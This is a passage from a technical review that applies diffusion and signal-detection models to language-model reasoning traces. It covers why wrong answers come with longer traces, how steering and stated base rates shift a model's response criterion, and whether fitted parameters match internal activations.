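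The right response to the unsettled questions was "cannot be determined", which the models chose 77.1 percent of the time when they answered directly and 62 to 67 percent of the time when they reasoned first. Accuracy on the control questions fell by only 1.7 points with reasoning. The decline was clearest in the three Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to decline, but their results were inconclusive, and the small Phi-3.5 did better with reasoning. The overall effect also became less certain when Bogdan let the effect of reasoning vary by question. The probability that it was negative fell to 93.5 percent, just under the study's 95 percent standard.

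The experiment also shows why researchers should assign longer reasoning instead of only observing it. When Bogdan used the number of steps the models wrote instead of the assigned prompt, the result reversed, and longer reasoning appeared to help on the unsettled questions. The number of steps depends partly on how an attempt is going, so attempts with many steps differ from the rest in other ways. When the analysis used only the variation in steps due to the assigned prompt, the harmful effect returned.

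Bogdan's explanation is that extra reasoning adds noise when a model can't tell how reliable its evidence is. In a diffusion model, this would count as worse evidence. But a response bias could produce the same figures. If writing out arguments makes a model more willing to commit to an answer, it will choose "cannot be determined" less often on every kind of question and make more errors on unsettled ones. Separating these explanations requires one error rate for settled questions and another for unsettled ones.

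### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily they give one of the answers. Call a "yes" a hit when yes is correct and a false alarm when no is correct. H is the proportion of hits among the cases where yes is correct, and FA is the proportion of false alarms among the others. As Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, set out, two measures follow:

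d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is higher when the model distinguishes the cases better. The criterion, c, is positive when the model leans towards "no" and negative when it leans towards "yes".

Suppose a model answers "yes" for 90 percent of prime numbers and 20 percent of composite ones. Then z(H) is 1.28 and z(FA) is −0.84, so d' is 2.1 and c is −0.22. After a user says the numbers are surely prime, the rates rise to 96 and 36 percent. d' is still 2.1, but c has dropped to −0.70. Accuracy on an equal mix of primes and composites falls from 85 to 80 percent, although the model distinguishes them as well as before.

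In Bogdan's experiment, a hit is choosing "cannot be determined" for an unanswerable question. The hit rate fell from 77 percent before reasoning to about 64 percent afterwards. Suppose the false alarm rate, the share of answerable questions for which the models wrongly chose that answer, fell from 10 percent to 5 percent. Then d' would be 2.0 in both cases, and only the criterion would have moved. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 10 percent, d' would have dropped to about 1.65. To find out which happened, an experimenter could add answerable questions that also offer "cannot be determined" as an option.

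These measures don't correspond one-to-one to the diffusion model's parameters. If the boundary separation rises from 2 to 3 and the drift rate stays at 1, accuracy on both kinds of question rises from 88 to 95 percent, and d' rises from 2.4 to 3.3. Sensitivity therefore depends on both caution and evidence quality. The criterion has a similar limitation, because a shifted starting point and a shifted drift rate can change the answers identically. Only the reasoning lengths can separate these causes, and the studies that apply signal detection to language models use answers, not lengths. They can test whether a manipulation changes only bias, but not how it affects caution.

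### Moving the criterion in language models

A sensible judge gives the more common answer more readily, so stating a base rate should move the criterion but not sensitivity. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, whether German texts were by a human or an AI. Some prompts stated that 20 percent of the texts came from an AI, and others stated 80 percent. Laubrock calculated sensitivity from how the models' probabilities ranked the texts, so a shift that was the same for every text would not have affected it.

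The higher base rate moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either base rate, so the criterion could not move. Sensitivity also changed, by 0.14 on average. The 95 percent interval for that change excluded zero in 28 comparisons, compared with about four expected by chance. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough at both base rates, the criterion moved every time and sensitivity moved in three.

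The order of the two options had a similar effect, with an average change of 0.78 in the criterion and 0.16 in sensitivity. Both manipulations mainly affect bias, but they also change sensitivity slightly. The changes in sensitivity had no consistent direction, so averaging over both orders, as Laubrock did for the main results, can remove much of the problem. These changes still matter to anyone looking for small effects, because the average effect of assistant training on sensitivity, the study's main subject, was only −0.34.

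Laubrock also compared the shifts with those of an ideal observer, whose log-odds for "AI" would rise by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two base rates. The raw models' log-odds moved by 0.18 to 1.40. After assistant training, five of the six models moved by 3.67 to 10.93, more than the base rates justify, partly because the trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general. The shift also varied more from text to text, and an uneven shift can change the ranking of the texts and therefore the sensitivity. An experimenter who uses base rates to move a starting point should expect the size of the shift to depend heavily on the model.

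Dong and colleagues studied when models decide to act. On one test of deciding whether to call a software tool, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy (65 and 64 percent), but Gemma seldom called the tool and Phi called it most of the time. Their own test has 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. Each question has a score from −3 to 3 for how much the action would help. A model's sensitivity is how steeply its rate of "yes" answers rises with the score, and its criterion is the score at which it answers "yes" half the time.

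They moved the criterion by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activations while it runs. They then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. On held-out questions, Qwen3-8B's criterion went from 2.33 to −2.11, while its sensitivity went from 0.47 to 0.55. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four models. In two of them, the change was within 0.12 according to a test designed to show that a change is small. The test was inconclusive for the other two.

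This is less impressive than it looks, because Dong and colleagues chose steering strengths that left sensitivity close to its original value. Results on outside tests, which played no part in this choice, are more convincing. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and outside test. On the five outside tests that allowed a measurement from answer probabilities, the change in how well the models ranked the cases was equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.02. Steering can therefore shift a language model's bias with almost no change in its sensitivity. Training on the correct answers, by contrast, both raised sensitivity and moved the criterion close to zero in all four models.

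Even when an intervention moves only the criterion, the shift can have more than one cause. Dong and colleagues also asked questions in reverse, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that answering "no" meant choosing to act. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "no". The training that moved the criterion did so largely by changing the preference for the word "yes". An experimenter who measures a model's starting point for "prime" should therefore also ask the model whether the number is composite.

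Sampling temperature is a poor tool for changing the criterion because it also changes d'. Jon-Paul Cacioli, whose work Dong and colleagues cite, has nevertheless drawn an analogy between the two. Suppose a model's log-odds for "yes" are 3 whenever yes is correct and −1 whenever no is correct. At a temperature of 1, it answers "yes" in 95 percent of the first cases and 27 percent of the second, so d' is 2.3 and c is −0.53. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds. The rates become 82 and 38 percent, d' falls to 1.2, and c moves to −0.30, even though the ranking of the cases by log-odds stays the same. Researchers can avoid this by working from the probabilities when they have access to them, but a reasoning model's final probabilities depend on a trace that the temperature has already affected.

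### An experiment that crosses all three

Each of these studies changes one thing at a time, and most measure either lengths or biases but not both. A factorial experiment would vary difficulty, caution and base rates together and record every answer and every length. A model could read a short text and decide which of two authors, A or B, wrote it. The experiment would have eight conditions, from every combination of:

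- distinctive or less distinctive texts, matched in length so that hard texts take no longer to read or copy
- an instruction to answer as soon as one author seems more likely, or to answer only when confident
- a statement that the authors wrote equally many of the texts, or that A wrote three quarters of them

With 1,000 runs per condition, split evenly between the two authors' texts, this would take 8,000 runs and around 10 million tokens. A few texts with many runs each would be best, so that every text can have its own drift rate.

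Combining difficulty and caution is informative even before anyone fits a model. The table shows the diffusion model's predictions if the careful instruction raises the boundary separation from 2 to 3 and the harder texts lower the drift rate from 1 to 0.5.

| | Distinctive texts | Less distinctive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Quick instruction | 762 tokens, 88% | 924 tokens, 73% |
| Careful instruction | 1,358 tokens, 95% | 1,905 tokens, 82% |

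The careful instruction adds about 600 tokens to the traces for easy texts and 980 to those for hard ones. If it only made the model wordier by a fixed amount, it would add the same number to both and not change accuracy. If it changed latent speed, it would multiply both lengths by roughly the same factor, and the traces for hard texts would average about 1,650 tokens instead of 1,905.

The rival views also differ about the other manipulations:

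| View | Careful instruction | Harder texts | Base rate favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Wider boundaries only: longer, more variable and more accurate | Lower drift rate only: longer and less accurate | Shifted start only: A answers come sooner than B answers |
| Processing tree | More answers worked out, same guessing | Fewer answers worked out, same guessing | More guesses of A, nothing else |
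| Latent speed | All lengths multiplied by a similar factor | Longer, through the text's time intensity | No prediction |
| Length does not time a decision | Longer, but about as accurate | Length follows how hard the text looks | More A answers, with no matching pattern in the lengths |

A researcher checking whether the base rate affects only bias should be careful with d'. In a diffusion process with a drift rate of 1 and a boundary separation of 2, moving the starting point from 1 to 1.4 lowers d' from 2.36 to 2.27, even though the evidence is unchanged. Log-odds avoid the problem. If P_A is the accuracy on texts by A and P_B the accuracy on texts by B, then

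ln(P_A / (1 − P_A)) + ln(P_B / (1 − P_B)) = 2va/s²

whatever the starting point. In this example the sum is 2.0 + 2.0 without the bias and 3.1 + 0.9 with it.

The analysis should let each manipulation change every parameter and see which ones move. A reasonable standard would be that the target changes by at least 20 percent while boundary separation and drift rate, when not the target, stay within 10 percent of their original values. The comparison should always use the instruction the experimenter assigned, not the length the model happened to write. If a manipulation fails this standard, interrupting some of the traces would help explain why. If the careful instruction raised the estimated drift rate, and the preferred answer at 300 tokens was also more accurate than under the quick instruction, the instruction probably did improve the evidence. If that answer was no more accurate, the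 higher drift rate would more likely be an error of the fitted model.

Another instruction could ask the AI model to explain its reasoning fully for a beginner. This would target the non-decision component, so it should lengthen the traces without changing accuracy, boundaries or drift rate. But explanations vary in length from run to run, and this variation can look like caution. If the fitted boundaries were wider under this instruction, the estimates of caution in the other conditions would be hard to trust.

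## Why wrong answers come with longer traces

Researchers can also test a diffusion model without intervening, by comparing the lengths of traces that lead to right and wrong answers. Reasoning models usually write more when they get a question wrong. *U-Space* (2026), for example, pooled results from three models and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, although the two distributions overlapped a lot. The simplest diffusion model can't produce this pattern on a single question, but several more complicated explanations can account for it.

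### What a diffusion model predicts about errors

If the drift rate is constant and the start is halfway between the boundaries, every path to the wrong boundary has a mirror image that reaches the right boundary after the same time. With v = 1, a = 2 and s = 1, the drift makes the mirror image 7.4 times as likely, however long the path is. Right answers are therefore 7.4 times as common as wrong ones at every length, and both have the same average length.

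People don't behave this way on hard tasks. *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability* (Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth, 2026) analysed a memory test in which 132 people judged whether they had studied a word earlier. Participants took 253 milliseconds longer on average when they failed to recognise a studied word than when they recognised it.

The standard explanation is that the drift rate varies from trial to trial. Suppose an AI model has a drift rate of 2 on half its runs, perhaps because it happens to use a good method, and 0.2 on the rest. The boundary separation is 2 on every run.

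| | Drift rate 2 | Drift rate 0.2 | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| Average right answer | 482 tokens | 987 tokens | 673 tokens |
| Average wrong answer | 482 tokens | 987 tokens | 965 tokens |

Within each half, right and wrong answers are equally long. When the halves are combined, wrong answers are longer because 96 percent of them come from the slow half. Accuracy also falls steadily with length, from 87 percent for traces that end at 200 tokens to 62 percent for those that end at 2,000, even though caution never changes.

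Long traces are more often wrong because weak evidence causes both the length and the errors, so their higher error rate doesn't mean this model should stop sooner. Raising the boundary separation to 3 doubles the average trace from 734 to 1,466 tokens and raises accuracy from 79 to 82 percent.

A starting point that varies between runs makes wrong answers shorter than right ones instead. If the drift rate is 1 and the starting point is 0.6 on half the runs and 1.4 on the other half, wrong answers average 554 tokens and right ones 691. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that most errors then come from runs that started near the wrong boundary and had little distance to cover. A language model's starting point is unlikely to vary on a single question, so its short errors would more likely be hasty guesses.

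Slow errors don't prove that the drift rate varies. Sun and colleagues tried to replace the random variation in their model with measured causes, such as how common each word was and the brain activity recorded on each trial. This worked on simulated data. On the real data, the measurements explained a lot about the drift rate, but the estimate of random variation hardly fell. They conclude that something else helped produce the slow errors.

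### People and models on the same problems

Wang used the data behind de Varda's correlation between trace length and human response time to compare how long people and reasoning models took on wrong answers. Three tasks had enough errors to study. H-ARC uses the coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC challenge, INTUIT asks for physical and social inferences from short stories, and Cortes tests reasoning about relations. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and the two gpt-oss models.

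On H-ARC, Wang had at least 298 scored answers from each of four models. Their wrong traces were much longer than their right ones. The difference in average log length was 1.47 to 3.13 standard deviations, compared with −0.10 for people. But these models failed 80 to 95 percent of the puzzles (QwQ-32B solved only 20 of 400), and the few they solved were probably the easiest.

To compare attempts at the same puzzle, Wang fitted a regression:

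log t = α + βc + γ(c × M) + agent effect + item effect + error

Here t is the time or trace length, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for an AI model and 0 for a person. The item effect gives each puzzle its own typical length, so β is the difference between people's right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, and γ is the models' difference minus people's. The estimate of γ was −0.66, with a 95 percent interval from −0.81 to −0.50. This means the ratio of time or trace length on right answers to that on wrong answers was about half as large for the models as for people.

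Wang also fitted people and models separately. The table converts those results to percentages.

| Task | People's right attempts | Models' right traces | γ in the joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 27% longer than wrong ones | 24% shorter than wrong ones | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter | −0.41 |
| Cortes | 52% longer | 36% longer | −0.97 |

On Cortes, people and models behave alike in the separate fits but show the largest difference of all in the joint fit. The joint fit includes about 13,500 human attempts and only 348 model traces, so the item effects mostly reflect which problems people find slow. They do little to adjust for the long, wrong traces on problems that are hard only for the models, and the models' apparent effect changes sign. The same distortion may exaggerate the H-ARC result, since the separate fits differ by only 0.51 there. The Cortes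 figures are also uncertain because the models made so few errors.

A more basic limit is that each model produced only one output per item, so the right and wrong traces for any puzzle come from different models. If DeepSeek-R1 solves a puzzle and QwQ-32B writes an unusually long trace and fails, the puzzle may be harder for QwQ-32B. That is consistent with each model having a constant drift rate on each puzzle.

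### Repeated attempts by the same model

*ShorterBetter* avoids this limit because it compares right and wrong responses from the same model to the same problem. Wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 5,910 for a larger one. At least for these two models, differences in question difficulty can't explain the whole gap.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, drew ten responses per question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters and ranked each set by length. On competition maths, one model was most accurate in its shortest responses and the other in its second shortest. On grade-school maths, accuracy peaked at the second shortest response for one model and the fourth shortest for the other, then declined as responses got longer. The small rise at the start suggests a few of the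 shortest responses were hasty guesses.

Su and colleagues suspect that the extra text introduces mistakes. Their data can't show this, because the same decline appears in the mixture above, where more reasoning helps. They also stopped every response at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers to the competition problems averaged over 6,000 tokens, so many were probably cut off.

A cap on output length may also explain part of why models differed when Zhai and colleagues grouped traces by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed in its longest group, as did that of a distilled 7B model, which fell from a peak of 91.1 percent to 24.4. QwQ-32B declined much less, from 93.3 to 73.3 percent, and Qwen3 held up best. Zhai and colleagues set a cap of 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 words. A word normally takes at least one token, so the cap can't have limited all of Qwen3's output.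 If the cap did cut off the DeepSeek models, some of the traces in which they appear to struggle were unfinished.

Caps explain only part of the difference in length. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that even among complete responses well below a limit of 32,000 tokens, longer ones were more often wrong. The pattern was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained on example solutions.

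### Length as a sign of uncertainty

If long traces are more often wrong, a user can treat length as a warning. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, measured how well this works using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 50 percent is no better than guessing, and 100 percent is perfect. One 32B model, OpenThinker2, averaged 72.8 percent over ten datasets, ranging from 61.6 to 81.0. Across the six reasoning models studied, length did about as well as asking the model how confident it was. Adding the two signals together usually worked better than using either alone.

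To look for the cause, Devic and colleagues then sorted maths questions by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o, and found that length still predicted errors among questions with similar ratings. This only partly controls for difficulty, because questions with the same rating may differ in how hard they are for the model answering them.

They also tested whether the effect came from GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which encourages a model to make its wrong answers longer. A small model's average AUROC rose from 55.8 to 58.5 percent after training with GRPO, and to 59.1 percent with a variant that removes the division. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the division, though both gains are small.

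Devic and colleagues traced the signal to words such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model could easily have gone in a different direction. Counting these words predicted errors about as well as length did. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found a simpler reason for this. Longer traces contain more of every word. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the AUROC of a hedging-word count fell from 81 to 47 percent once Althoubi removed the effect of length. Hedges per token did slightly better than chance, which fits Wang's finding that wrong H-ARC traces contained a little more hedging than right ones of the same length.

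Althoubi also disputes the claim that length becomes informative only after training in reasoning. On MATH-500, the average AUROC was 87 percent for four reasoning models and 88 percent for four models answering without reasoning, two of which were the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. Answer format mattered more, with AUROC ranging from 76 to 97 percent on open-ended maths and from 52 to 80 percent on multiple choice, where lengths vary less. Wrong answers can also run longer without a separate trace. In Wang's data, DeepSeek-V3, which has none, wrote more when it got a Cortes problem wrong.

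A warning threshold chosen on one benchmark may not suit another. For all eight models in Althoubi's study, length predicted errors less well on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, and *SELFDOUBT* describes length as an inconsistent predictor across models. The bigger problem for a process model is that these scores pool many questions, so a high AUROC could mean only that the AI model writes more on hard questions and gets more of them wrong.

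### Giving up and carrying on

People's failed attempts may be short because they give up. Among failed human attempts at H-ARC, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 grid edits, and the slowest quarter had 79. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the difference between right and wrong attempts halved. The difference was also larger on the hardest puzzles than on the easiest, as expected if people abandon puzzles that seem hopeless.

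Suppose a puzzle takes ten minutes once the solver has found the right approach. People who see no way forward may quit after four minutes, so failed attempts are shorter than successful ones. An AI model that never quits might try one approach after another for half an hour and then answer wrongly. The basic diffusion model cannot represent quitting, because every run must end at one of the two boundaries.

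Wang describes the choice as a comparison of costs and benefits. Another step is worth taking if

E[V(next state) − V(current state)] > κ

where V is the value of stopping with the best answer so far and κ is the cost of the step. A model may carry on because it overestimates its chance of progress, or because its training put little cost on extra text.

Zhai and colleagues offer a proof that training must have this effect if it rewards right answers and ignores length. In their model, a problem needs K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. They conclude that no strategy with a finite average length is optimal. Their conclusion holds only if the AI model can't detect when it has succeeded. If it can, it could stop after the Kth success, which takes K/p attempts on average, and always be right. With K = 3 and p = 0.2, that is 15 attempts. Their argument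 still supports the weaker claim that, under such a reward, a model gains nothing by abandoning a problem it hasn't solved.

Some models seem to give up on the hardest problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that as puzzles became more complex, reasoning models' traces grew longer, then shortened as accuracy approached zero. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) found a similar decline in trace length on large puzzles and suggested a "frustration" effect. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the models were just avoiding very long lists of moves, as they sometimes stated in their output. Su and colleagues tested two models on competition problems. One averaged 7,387 tokens on problems that it always failed but the other sometimes solved, and 6,500 on problems that neither ever solved. This drop is better evidence of giving up, because these problems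 don't require long lists, but the other model didn't show the same pattern. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Loops and falling thresholds

A few very long traces can also create a large gap in average length. After Devic and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, its wrong traces on trivia questions averaged 2,846 characters and its right ones 795. The medians were much closer, at 836 and 631, so most of the difference in averages came from a few very long failures. Repetition is one likely cause. Wrong Cortes traces repeated more of their own phrases than right ones of similar length. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate fell from 13.5 percent at low effort to 3 percent at high effort, where it got stuck in repetitive reasoning.

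Some long failures aren't loops. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) counted how often models backtracked, or dropped one line of reasoning and tried another. Wrong traces contained more backtracks than right ones in almost every comparison, even at similar lengths, and the backtracks were usually shorter. This looks more like a search that keeps failing, which a diffusion model would represent as weak evidence.

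Wrong answers may also come with longer traces because the boundaries close in over time. If both boundaries are a distance b from the midpoint when a trace ends, the odds of a right answer are exp(2vb/s²) to 1. With v = 1 and s = 1, accuracy falls from 88 percent to 73 percent as b shrinks from 1 to 0.5. If the boundaries do close in, long traces should end with more uncertainty than short ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that average uncertainty fell by similar amounts over right and wrong traces. This is mild evidence against the boundaries closing in by much, but a proper test would sort the traces by length.

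### What repeated samples would show

Most of these explanations fit the pooled data. They make different predictions if a researcher samples one question many times:

| Explanation | Lengths on one question | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions mixed with easy ones | Right and wrong equally long | The gap appears only when questions are pooled |
| Evidence varies between runs | Wrong longer | The gap grows with caution; long and short traces end equally certain |
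| Falling threshold | Wrong longer | Long traces end less certain |
| Failure to give up | Wrong longer, some by a lot | Forced answers stop improving long before the end |
| Repetition loops | A few wrong traces extremely long, medians close | Repeated text |

In the mixture example, raising the boundary separation from 2 to 3 widens the gap in trace length between wrong and right answers from 292 tokens to 863. With 250 runs at a separation of 2, the gap would be about two and a half times its standard error, so a few hundred runs of one question should usually reveal variation this strong. More than one explanation may apply to the same model. The researcher should remove loops first because they can hide the other explanations.

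Existing data allow a first check of whether wrong answers are still longer when the model and problem are the same. Althoubi released the length and correctness of 74,944 responses, eight from each of eight models on 1,171 problems, along with the reason each response ended. A researcher could drop the responses that hit the token limit, compare the lengths of right and wrong answers by the same model to the same problem, and average the differences over problems.

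Wang proposes testing whether continuing to reason is worthwhile by randomly assigning token budgets to runs of the same question and asking the model for an answer when the budget runs out. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, the long failures are a drawback of a strategy that works on average. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the model should have given up sooner.

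## Whether fitted parameters match what happens inside the model

Several explanations of a long trace can fit the same answers and trace lengths. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record activations, the numbers the model computes internally at each token, and check whether they change as a fitted parameter implies. No published study seems to fit a full diffusion model to traces, so the evidence so far comes from other behavioural models and from models of the activations.

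### Gathering evidence from four buttons

The most complete comparison is in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, which used a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the other three show it 50 percent. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the button that favours red. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round. Presses earn nothing, so only the final choice counts.

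The researchers analysed 4,600 games by 46 people and at least 1,400 games in each of 36 LLM conditions. The conditions covered 28 models, eight of which played at both low and high reasoning effort. A perfect player would win 67.8 percent of games, and people won about 61 percent. The researchers divided each player's shortfall into a sampling loss, from pressing uninformative buttons, and an inference loss, from drawing the wrong conclusion from the colours seen.

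High effort reduced the inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points and the sampling loss by 3.0. At high effort, the models lost an average of 2.9 points to inference and 5.1 to sampling, whereas people lost 5.8 to inference and 1.5 to sampling.

These gains did not increase with the number of tokens. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and 2,000 to 5,000 before the final choice, but its sampling loss fell by about 6 points and its inference loss by about 7.

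To explain the choices, the researchers fitted a model that keeps a running score for each button. A red result is 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from the others, so it adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, to the score. A green result is a fifth as likely, so it subtracts 1.61. Each result also has a weight that depends on when it came. If h is a button's score after T rounds and e is the evidence about that button in round u, then

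h = sum of w(u) × e(u)

w(u) = exp(−β(T − u)) if β is positive, and exp(β(u − 1)) if β is negative

The memory parameter, β, is zero for a player who weights all rounds equally. A positive β gives more weight to recent rounds, and a negative β gives more to early ones. The final choice follows

P(choose button k) ∝ ω_k exp(κ h_k)

where κ is how strongly the choice depends on the scores and ω_k is a fixed preference for button k. A similar equation covers the presses. It multiplies the scores by a strategy parameter, m, that has more effect as evidence accumulates, and it adds a tendency to repeat the last press and a penalty for pressing an unavailable button.

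For every player, the fitted model predicted new games better than a baseline that used only how often the player chose each button. This baseline is easy to beat, but the researchers also showed that their method could recover known parameters from simulated games. High effort generally moved β closer to zero and raised κ, which brought the models closer to people.

The model has no stopping rule, because the game fixes the number of rounds, and it doesn't use trace length. It can therefore show how reasoning changes the use of evidence, but it can't measure caution. κ measures how closely a choice follows the evidence, which is different from caution, or how much evidence the player waits for.

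### The activations of gpt-oss-20b

The researchers chose gpt-oss-20b for the internal comparison. Its fitted parameters changed a great deal with effort:

| | Low effort | High effort | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (β) | −2.34 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Effect of the scores on the final choice (κ) | 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Effect of the scores on presses (m) | 2.04 | 0.45 | 1.74 |

At low effort, the second round counts for a tenth as much as the first, and the third for a hundredth. The traces for one 15-round game show how this might happen. Button C came up red in the first two rounds. By the end, C had shown five reds and two greens, and A had shown three reds and one green. An ideal player would give A a 44 percent chance of being the biased button and C 29 percent. In the low-effort trace, the model noted only that C had been red twice, and it chose C. In the high-effort trace, it listed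 all 15 results, counted them twice and chose A, which was correct.

To look for the same difference inside the model, the researchers recorded activations in 50 games at each effort level, averaging over the last five tokens of the trace in every round. A linear predictor trained on these averages predicted the button the model chose with an R² above 0.8. They then calculated the typical activations for each choice and followed one game in which the evidence switched from favouring C to favouring A at about round 11. At high effort, the activations moved away from C's typical pattern in round 12, passed briefly through B's, and stayed closest to A's from round 14. At low effort, they stayed closest to C's throughout.

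This agrees with the fitted memory in both conditions, but it is only one game. The activations also come from the end of the trace, where the model may have settled on a letter to write, so they could reflect the next press instead of a belief about which button is biased. The printed record, apparently of the same game, has evidence for both readings. In round 4 only D was available, yet the high-effort activations stayed closest to C's pattern, which suggests a belief. In round 13 only B was available, so the next press may explain why the activations were briefly closest to B's pattern.

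The low-effort fit has a more serious problem, which is that it underpredicts accuracy. With its fitted values, the equations predict that gpt-oss-20b should name the right button in only about 26 percent of games, while the model's reported losses at low effort imply that it was right in 46 percent. The prediction is low because a single result has nearly all the influence, and even that influence is small. The same β has to describe both the presses and the final choice, so it may mostly reflect how the model pressed buttons. The large m at low effort may also compensate for a memory that holds almost nothing after the first round. A match between activations and this β is therefore weak evidence that the β is right.

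A more convincing test would use hundreds of games in which the evidence changes direction at different times. If β describes something inside the model, the activations should follow the change more slowly, or not at all, in the conditions where β is most negative. Even then, the result would show only that the information in the activations about the favoured button changes along with the fitted memory. It would not show that memory and κ depend on separate parts of the model.

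### How much each letter counts

Xue and colleagues measured the weight of each piece of evidence without assuming a memory rule. In their letter-counting task, the standard sequence had 40 letters, for example 22 of one target letter and 18 of the other. They filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply to every letter except the last. At the last letter, each model answered the same sequence once directly and once after a reasoning trace, so any difference between the two answers arose after the model had seen every letter.

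For each model and condition, they used about 200 sequences to fit the equation

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error

Here y is how strongly the final answer leaned towards one target letter, and x is 1 at positions where that letter appeared, −1 where the other target letter appeared and 0 elsewhere. The weight w is how much a letter at a given position swayed the answer. A model that counts correctly gives every position the same weight.

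When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the largest weights, the first had a small peak, and those in the middle had little effect. They assigned the correct answer a probability of about 50%. After reasoning, the weights were nearly equal across the sequence.

Xue and colleagues point out that uneven weights have more than one possible cause. Suppose a model retains 95 percent of its running total each time a new letter arrives. A letter 20 places from the end then keeps 36 percent of its original influence. A model with perfect memory would produce the same weights if it attended slightly more to each new letter than to the one before. The equation measures the combined effect of attention and memory, so the weights alone can't determine a memory parameter such as β.

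The researchers also recorded attention in four of the models. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation. They expected that even fitted weights might come from attending evenly to the letters. But when the models answered, with or without reasoning, their attention to the original letters was concentrated on the first and last ones. At the end of the example traces, part of the models' attention went to the running counts they had written.

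Xue and colleagues conclude that reasoning probably builds a count that the model lacks when it answers directly. They acknowledge that the model may instead form a count as it processes the letters, and that reasoning only helps it use that count. This second explanation would be more plausible if a simple predictor could recover the running count from the model's activations after each letter. If editing the counts in a trace changed the answer accordingly, we would know that the model relies on what it has written.

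### Is recounting part of the decision?

The length of these traces grew far more with the number of letters than with the closeness of the counts, which is hard to explain with a simple accumulator. Going from 24 against 16 to 21 against 19 cuts the difference to a quarter. If that lowers the drift rate from 2 to 0.5, with a boundary separation of 2, the average trace should grow from 482 tokens to 924. Adding letters in the same proportions should not change the trace length if the drift rate depends on the proportions, and should shorten the trace if it depends on the difference in counts.

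Two features of the experiment may have weakened the effect of closeness. The prompt stated the proportions, such as 0.55 and 0.45, so a model could have changed how much evidence it required based on how close the counts would be. The researchers also stopped traces at 4,096 tokens and kept the ones that reached this limit, which would hide some of the extra length on the hardest sequences. Neither feature explains why the number of letters had such a large effect.

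In defense of the diffusion model, the first count can reasonably be treated as overhead and assigned to the non-decision component, because any careful solver needs it. This is less convincing for a second count, because an AI model that rechecks close results but accepts clear ones is behaving as if it were gathering more evidence.

It may be better to treat each complete count as one piece of evidence. Suppose that counting takes 10 tokens per letter, and a model counts 1.2 times on average when the difference is clear and 1.6 times when it is small. With 40 letters, the traces average 480 and 640 tokens. With 60 letters, they average 720 and 960, so a small difference adds 240 tokens instead of 160. If recounting were only overhead and the decision came afterwards, a small difference would add the same number of tokens at both lengths.

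Xue and colleagues varied one factor at a time, so their data can't distinguish these two accounts. A new experiment could combine short and long sequences with clear and close counts, without stating the proportions in the prompt. It could also adapt a proposal by Xue and colleagues and give the model either correct intermediate counts or uninformative text of the same length. If recounting is overhead, the correct counts should remove most of the effect of sequence length and leave the effect of closeness.

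In a second experiment, the models played ten games in one conversation, without reasoning. They could answer before the last letter, but did so in only about 12 percent of games. This is weak evidence against a threshold, because waiting had no penalty. Deducting points for each extra letter would measure caution much better.

### Drift in hidden-state space

Other researchers model the activations directly. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* took the hidden state at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 chains of thought from eight older chat models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. This gave roughly 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. Each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so the researchers concentrated on 40 directions that covered about half of the variation.

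Their model has four regimes, each with its own typical movement and its own amount of noise:

next state = current state + V(M_z Vᵀ × current state + b_z) + noise

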